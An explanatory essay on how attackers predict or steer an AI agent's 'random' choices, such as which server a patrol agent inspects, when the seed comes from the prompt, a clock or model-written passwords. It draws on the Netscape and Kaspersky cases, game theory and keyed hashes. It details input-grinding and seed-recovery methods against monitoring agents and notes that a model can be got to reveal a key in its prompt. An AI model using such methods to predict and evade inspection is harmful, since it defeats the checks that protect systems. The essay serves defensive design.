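These figures assume that the hash scatters seeds as if at random, so some servers get more of the candidates than others. When the candidates are a few consecutive seconds, taking a plain remainder without hashing can be safer. It assigns four consecutive seconds to four different servers, which returns the attacker's chances to 25% and 75%. With ten seconds, the chances are 30% and 80%. With three, the attack succeeds every time under any rule.

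A finer clock makes the agent's choice harder to predict than better arithmetic does. If the timestamp shows microseconds and the clock actually advances in microseconds, the attacker has three million candidate timestamps instead of three and can predict the choice barely better than by guessing.

### Editing the input until the draw fits

Someone who knows the rule and can change the input can usually control the choice. Suppose the agent picks one of four servers by hashing the text of the request, and an attacker wants it to pick server B. The attacker adds a space or swaps a word, recalculates the hash, and repeats this until the result is B. Each version has a 1 in 4 chance of giving B, so the search takes four versions on average, and the chance that 20 versions all fail is only 0.3%. A cryptographic hash does not prevent this, because the attacker can find a suitable input by trial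 and error without reversing the hash.

Using several copies makes the attacker's search longer but not hard. If ten copies each hash the request together with their own number, about one version of the request in a million sends all ten to server B, and a computer can find one quickly. Finding a version that sends none of them to server A takes only 18 tries on average.

An attacker can also influence the choice by waiting to send the request until the timestamp gives the remainder they want. In a survey, an agent might assign respondents to two groups by whether their ticket number is odd or even. A clerk who sees that the next number is even can then decide which person gets it. The groups may then differ in other ways even though they are equal in size.

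Adding a random identifier to the hash stops the search only if the attacker has to finish the text before the system generates the identifier. Eastlake warns of this problem in draws that combine several public sources (*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, 2004). If the earlier sources supply most of the randomness, someone with even limited influence over the last one can calculate the possible outcomes and push towards the one they prefer. The last source should therefore be one that nobody can influence.

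### Netscape and the missing microseconds

In the 1990s, the Netscape browser encrypted credit card numbers with keys from a pseudo-random generator. In *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* (1996), Goldberg and Wagner describe decompiling the program and finding that the seed depended only on the time of day, the browser's process ID (the number the operating system gives to a running program), and the ID of the process that had started the browser.

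An attacker with an account on the same computer could list the process IDs with a standard command and learn the time to within a second by recording network traffic. Only the microseconds were unknown, which left a million possible seeds.

The attacker could also test each possible seed, because the browser sent an unencrypted value from the same generator as the secret key when it opened a connection. The attacker could calculate this value for each seed until one matched the intercepted value, then use that seed to calculate the key. Trying all million seeds took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time.

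An attacker without an account also had to guess the process IDs. Goldberg and Wagner calculated that this left at most 47 bits of uncertainty, although the American version of the browser advertised 128-bit security. In practice there was less uncertainty, because the second ID was often 1 and a popular mail program put its own process ID into its messages. An attacker could email a non-existent user on the computer and read a recent ID in the bounced reply. Karlton (1996), writing from Netscape to a mailing list, confirmed that the seed was the problem.

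A million possible seeds would have been enough for the patrol agent, whose attacker gets one strike and cannot test a guess beforehand. But an agent that takes many draws from one seed, such as a clock reading from the start of a long conversation, reveals the same kind of evidence as Netscape did. Each inspection the attacker observes rules out about three quarters of the remaining seeds, so ten inspections reduce a million seeds to about one, and the attacker can then predict every later draw.

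### A password manager that read the clock

*Kaspersky Password Manager* (2021), by the security research team Ledger Donjon, reports that the program's desktop version seeded each new password with only the current time in seconds. All copies with the same settings would therefore have produced the same password in the same second. Users did not notice because the program showed an animation of random characters for more than a second, which prevented them from generating two passwords within the same second.

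Over ten years, the program could have produced about 316 million passwords for a given set of characters, one for each second. A computer can try them all in minutes. Many websites show when a user opened an account, and an attacker who knows this time needs only about 100 guesses.

When picking letters, the program favoured those that are rare in ordinary language and re-ranked the alphabet after each pick. Ledger Donjon suspects that this was meant to defeat standard cracking tools, which try human-looking passwords first. It may have done so, but it did not protect against someone who knew the procedure and could run it for every possible second.

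Eastlake and colleagues had described this mistake in 2005 as "The Fallacy of Complex Manipulation". Their guide says that a secure generator must hide its inputs and internal workings from adversaries. A seed taken from a prompt isn't hidden from anyone who can read the prompt. Kaspersky eventually replaced the Windows generator with the operating system's secure one, and notified users in an October 2020 update that they had to replace some of their passwords.

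### Passwords written by language models

A model that writes its own seed doesn't need the clock, but an attacker can run the same model to learn which seeds it is likely to write. For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the AI security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password in each of 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` came up 18 times.

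Popular strength meters rated a password of this kind at around 100 bits. Irregular estimated about 27 bits by summing the Shannon entropy at each character position, compared with 98 for random characters. For GPT-5.2, an estimate based on token probabilities gave about 20 bits instead of 120. Even these low figures overstate how hard the password is to guess in one try. In Opus's sample, the most common password made up 36% of the answers, which corresponds to a min-entropy of 1.5 bits.

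If the patrol agent used such a password as its seed, the favourite password would send it to server D, because the character codes add up to 1,119, which leaves remainder 3. If all other passwords were spread evenly across the servers, the agent would inspect D 52% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1, the provider's maximum, did not help much, since the same password still came up in two of ten answers. The string method may do better, since longer reasoning made the models' strings more varied.

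The attacker first has to find out which model the agent uses, and the model's output can help. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for detecting leaked passwords, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and built Markov chains, simple statistical models that predict each character from the one before. For new passwords, the chains identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65% of the time. They can also generate likely guesses.

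GitGuardian applied its chains to 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub and classified 28,000 of them, less than 0.1%, as written by models. The company concludes that the problem is not widespread. In its sample, the GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but 52% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained "7!", so an attacker could still narrow the search.

An agent with access to a secure generator may not use it. Irregular found that the coding agent Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, usually ran a secure command when the prompt said "generate a password". When the prompt said "suggest a password", it tended to write the password itself.

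### How a fixed rule can replace the dice

A player who doesn't randomise can still be unpredictable if the opponent lacks some of the information behind the player's decisions. The economist John Harsanyi developed this idea in 1973, and game theorists call it purification.

Suppose there are only two servers, and a successful attack does 2 units of damage at A and 1 unit at B. If the agent inspects A with probability p, an attack on A does 2(1 − p) units of damage on average and an attack on B does p. The agent does best by making these equal, which gives p = 2/3.

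Now suppose that inspecting A costs slightly more than inspecting B, depending on how busy A is. The extra cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.09 units, and only the agent can see it. The agent inspects A if the extra cost is below 0.06 and B otherwise, without ever drawing a random number. The extra cost is below 0.06 two thirds of the time, so the attacker faces the same odds as before.

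The agent also has a reason to follow the rule. If the attacker strikes A with probability q, inspecting A prevents 2q units of damage on average and inspecting B prevents 1 − q, so inspecting A prevents 3q − 1 more. At q = 35.3%, this difference is 0.06, so the agent strictly prefers A when the extra cost is below 0.06 and B when it is above. The attacker does equally well at both servers, so it loses nothing by striking A with probability 35.3%. As the extra costs shrink towards zero, q approaches 1/3, its value in the original game.

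Harsanyi proved that small private differences in payoffs can support mixed strategies in this way in almost all finite games. In 1982, Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal gave general conditions under which players can replace mixed strategies with fixed rules based on private information. The other players must not see this information or anything correlated with it, and no single value of it can have a noticeable probability.

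A version 4 UUID that the attacker cannot see comes close enough to meeting these conditions if a good random source generated it. That attacker can predict a fixed hash of the UUID no better than a die roll. A timestamp in seconds is not private from the person who sent the request. Server load may be private but still follow the time of day, so someone who attacks at 3 a.m. can expect A to be quiet and the agent to inspect it.

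In a repeated game, the private information must also change unpredictably between rounds. If the load on server A changes slowly, an attacker who has seen the last inspection can make a good guess at the next one.

Unlike an agent that hashes a UUID, Harsanyi's agent has a reason to prefer one action, because the reduction in payoff makes that action strictly better. A UUID has no bearing on which server is worth inspecting, so an agent with this kind of arbitrary seed is as indifferent when it chooses as the absent-minded driver.

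### Death reads the prompt

Decision theorists have studied an opponent who can predict almost everything. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Death in Damascus*, retells the old story behind one such problem. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because their appointment had always been in Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death predicts which city the man will choose and goes there, so either choice is wrong.

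In his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", the philosopher Arif Ahmed gives the traveller the added option of paying a small fee to decide by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Schwarz's blog post about the paper, also titled *Dicing with death*, sets the value of survival at 10 and of death at 0. The coin saves the traveller half the time, so it is worth 5 minus the fee.

A hash of the date would never save the traveller, because Death, knowing the date and the rule, calculates the city and waits there. If Death knew only that the seed was one of three equally likely seconds, he could hash all three and go to the city that comes up most often. He would be right 75% of the time, and the traveller would survive 25% of the time instead of the 50% expected if Death couldn't predict the choice.

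Ahmed uses the case to argue against causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. If the traveller thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, going straight to one of them seems to be worth 5, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so the theory seems to recommend keeping the money. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Since choosing Aleppo is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, this theory recommends the coin.

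Schwarz replies that the traveller's beliefs shift during deliberation. A traveller who leans towards Damascus must conclude that Death is probably there, which makes Aleppo look better, and the same happens in reverse. Only complete indecision seems stable, so something other than reasoning has to break the tie. If Death cannot predict the tie-break, the undecided traveller also survives half the time without paying the fee.

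The hard case is when Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. A traveller who stays undecided then dies, because Death knows which city the tie-break will pick. Schwarz concludes that causal decision theory gives no stable recommendation in this case. Even a traveller who is sure to toss the coin has a reason not to, because Death can then only guess the city, and going straight to either one gives the same chance of survival without the fee. Schwarz still ranks tossing the coin as the best of the unstable options.

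Token sampling can break ties for a language model. If the model gives the names of two cities equal probability, the sampling software picks one. This makes the choice hard to predict only if the predictor cannot reproduce the sampling.

*New paper* (2017), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents another approach to such problems, Levinstein and Soares's functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a function that a predictor may also have calculated. This fits a context-derived seed almost literally, because the traveller and Death apply the same function to the same text. Replacing one hash with another therefore moves them both to the new city. The traveller has a chance of escape only with an input that Death lacks.

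### A key outside the context

Software can supply such an input with a keyed hash, which combines a field from the request with a secret key:

server = H(key, request number) mod 4

Here H is a cryptographic function such as HMAC, the standard keyed hash. The key stays in a separate tool, outside the model's context. The agent passes the tool a request number, and the tool returns the choice of server. An attacker who knows the request number, the whole prompt and the rule, but not the key, can predict the server correctly no more than 25% of the time.

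The same number always gives the same server, so a retry gets the server it got the first time, and a supervisor who has the key can check old choices. Copies can also coordinate in secret. If two agents hash the date with a shared key to choose between the cafés, they will choose the same one, but a stranger who has read their prompts cannot tell which.

Eastlake and colleagues say that a few hundred random bits, generated at start-up or once a day, are enough to produce a long series of secure values. One technique they describe hashes a secret seed with successive integers and reveals only part of each result.

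The main drawback is that someone has to build the tool and protect the key. Anyone who steals the key can work out all past and future draws. Putting the key in the system prompt would be easier but much less safe. The model might copy the key into its reasoning, someone might get the model to reveal it, and everyone with access to the logs could read it.

A keyed hash also fails if an attacker can repeat a request. If the tool hashes only the request's text, the attacker can send a request, see which server the agent inspects, then send the same text again and attack a different server. The tool should therefore include in the hash a new number that the system issues for each request and that users cannot choose. It should also limit how often a user can cancel and resubmit, because a user who sees the result could otherwise keep trying until it suits them.

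Drawing a fresh number from the operating system's secure generator is simpler because the software has no long-term key to protect. A repeated request gets a new draw, so the software must store the result if a retry should return the same one. A log alone does not prove that the operator drew only once, because the operator could have drawn several times and recorded only the result they liked.

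Outsiders can verify draws made with a keyed hash if the operator commits to the key in advance. The operator publishes a hash of each day's key in the morning and the key itself at night. Outsiders can then check that the key matches the hash and recalculate every draw, provided they also have the list of request numbers. The operator must not be able to choose those numbers after seeing the results. During the day, the published hash is useless to an attacker as long as the key is long and random. If the operator made the key from the clock, the attacker could test every possible time against the hash, as with Netscape.

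### Seeds that anyone can check

In some draws, outsiders should be able to work out the result. Every year, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, picks ten voting members for its nominating committee from a pool of volunteers. Eastlake wrote in 2004 that there were usually around 100 volunteers. The person who runs the draw needs a way to show that it was fair.

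In Eastlake's method, the organiser first publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact algorithm, and the names and dates of future lotteries. After the lotteries, the organiser sorts each set of winning numbers, joins the sets into one string and hashes it together with a counter. The organiser then divides the first hash by the number of volunteers and adds 1 to the remainder to get the list position of the first person chosen. The organiser removes that person from the list, increases the counter and repeats the calculation for the remaining volunteers.

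In Eastlake's example with 25 volunteers, the first division, by 25, selects number 17, and the second, by 24, selects number 7. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody can predict the result before the lotteries, not even the person who wrote the algorithm. Choosing ten people from 100 completely at random takes 44 bits of randomness, although Eastlake considers 40 enough in practice.

Eastlake discourages using stock prices, which Wolff had proposed for nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, because trading suspensions, mergers and changes of units have made them ambiguous. The list must also stay fixed after publication, even if some people on it turn out to be ineligible, because deleting a name would change the divisor and could change every selection. The organiser can skip ineligible people if they are selected.

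The IETF still uses the method. In response to feedback, its *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved all the lotteries to dates after the period for contesting the list. If the winning numbers came out while the list could still change, a challenger could calculate which change would help a particular candidate. The *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries with draws between 8 and 11 July. Mishra (2026) reported in *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* that nobody challenged the first round of selections.

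An agent could choose expense claims for an audit in the same way. The company would first fix the list of 400 claims and the rule for selecting 20 of them, then wait for the lottery. Employees could not adjust their claims to avoid the audit, because they would already have filed them. Anyone with the list could check afterwards that the agent had not singled anyone out. A public lottery would help the patrol agent only if it inspected the server as soon as the numbers came out, because its attacker can read them too.
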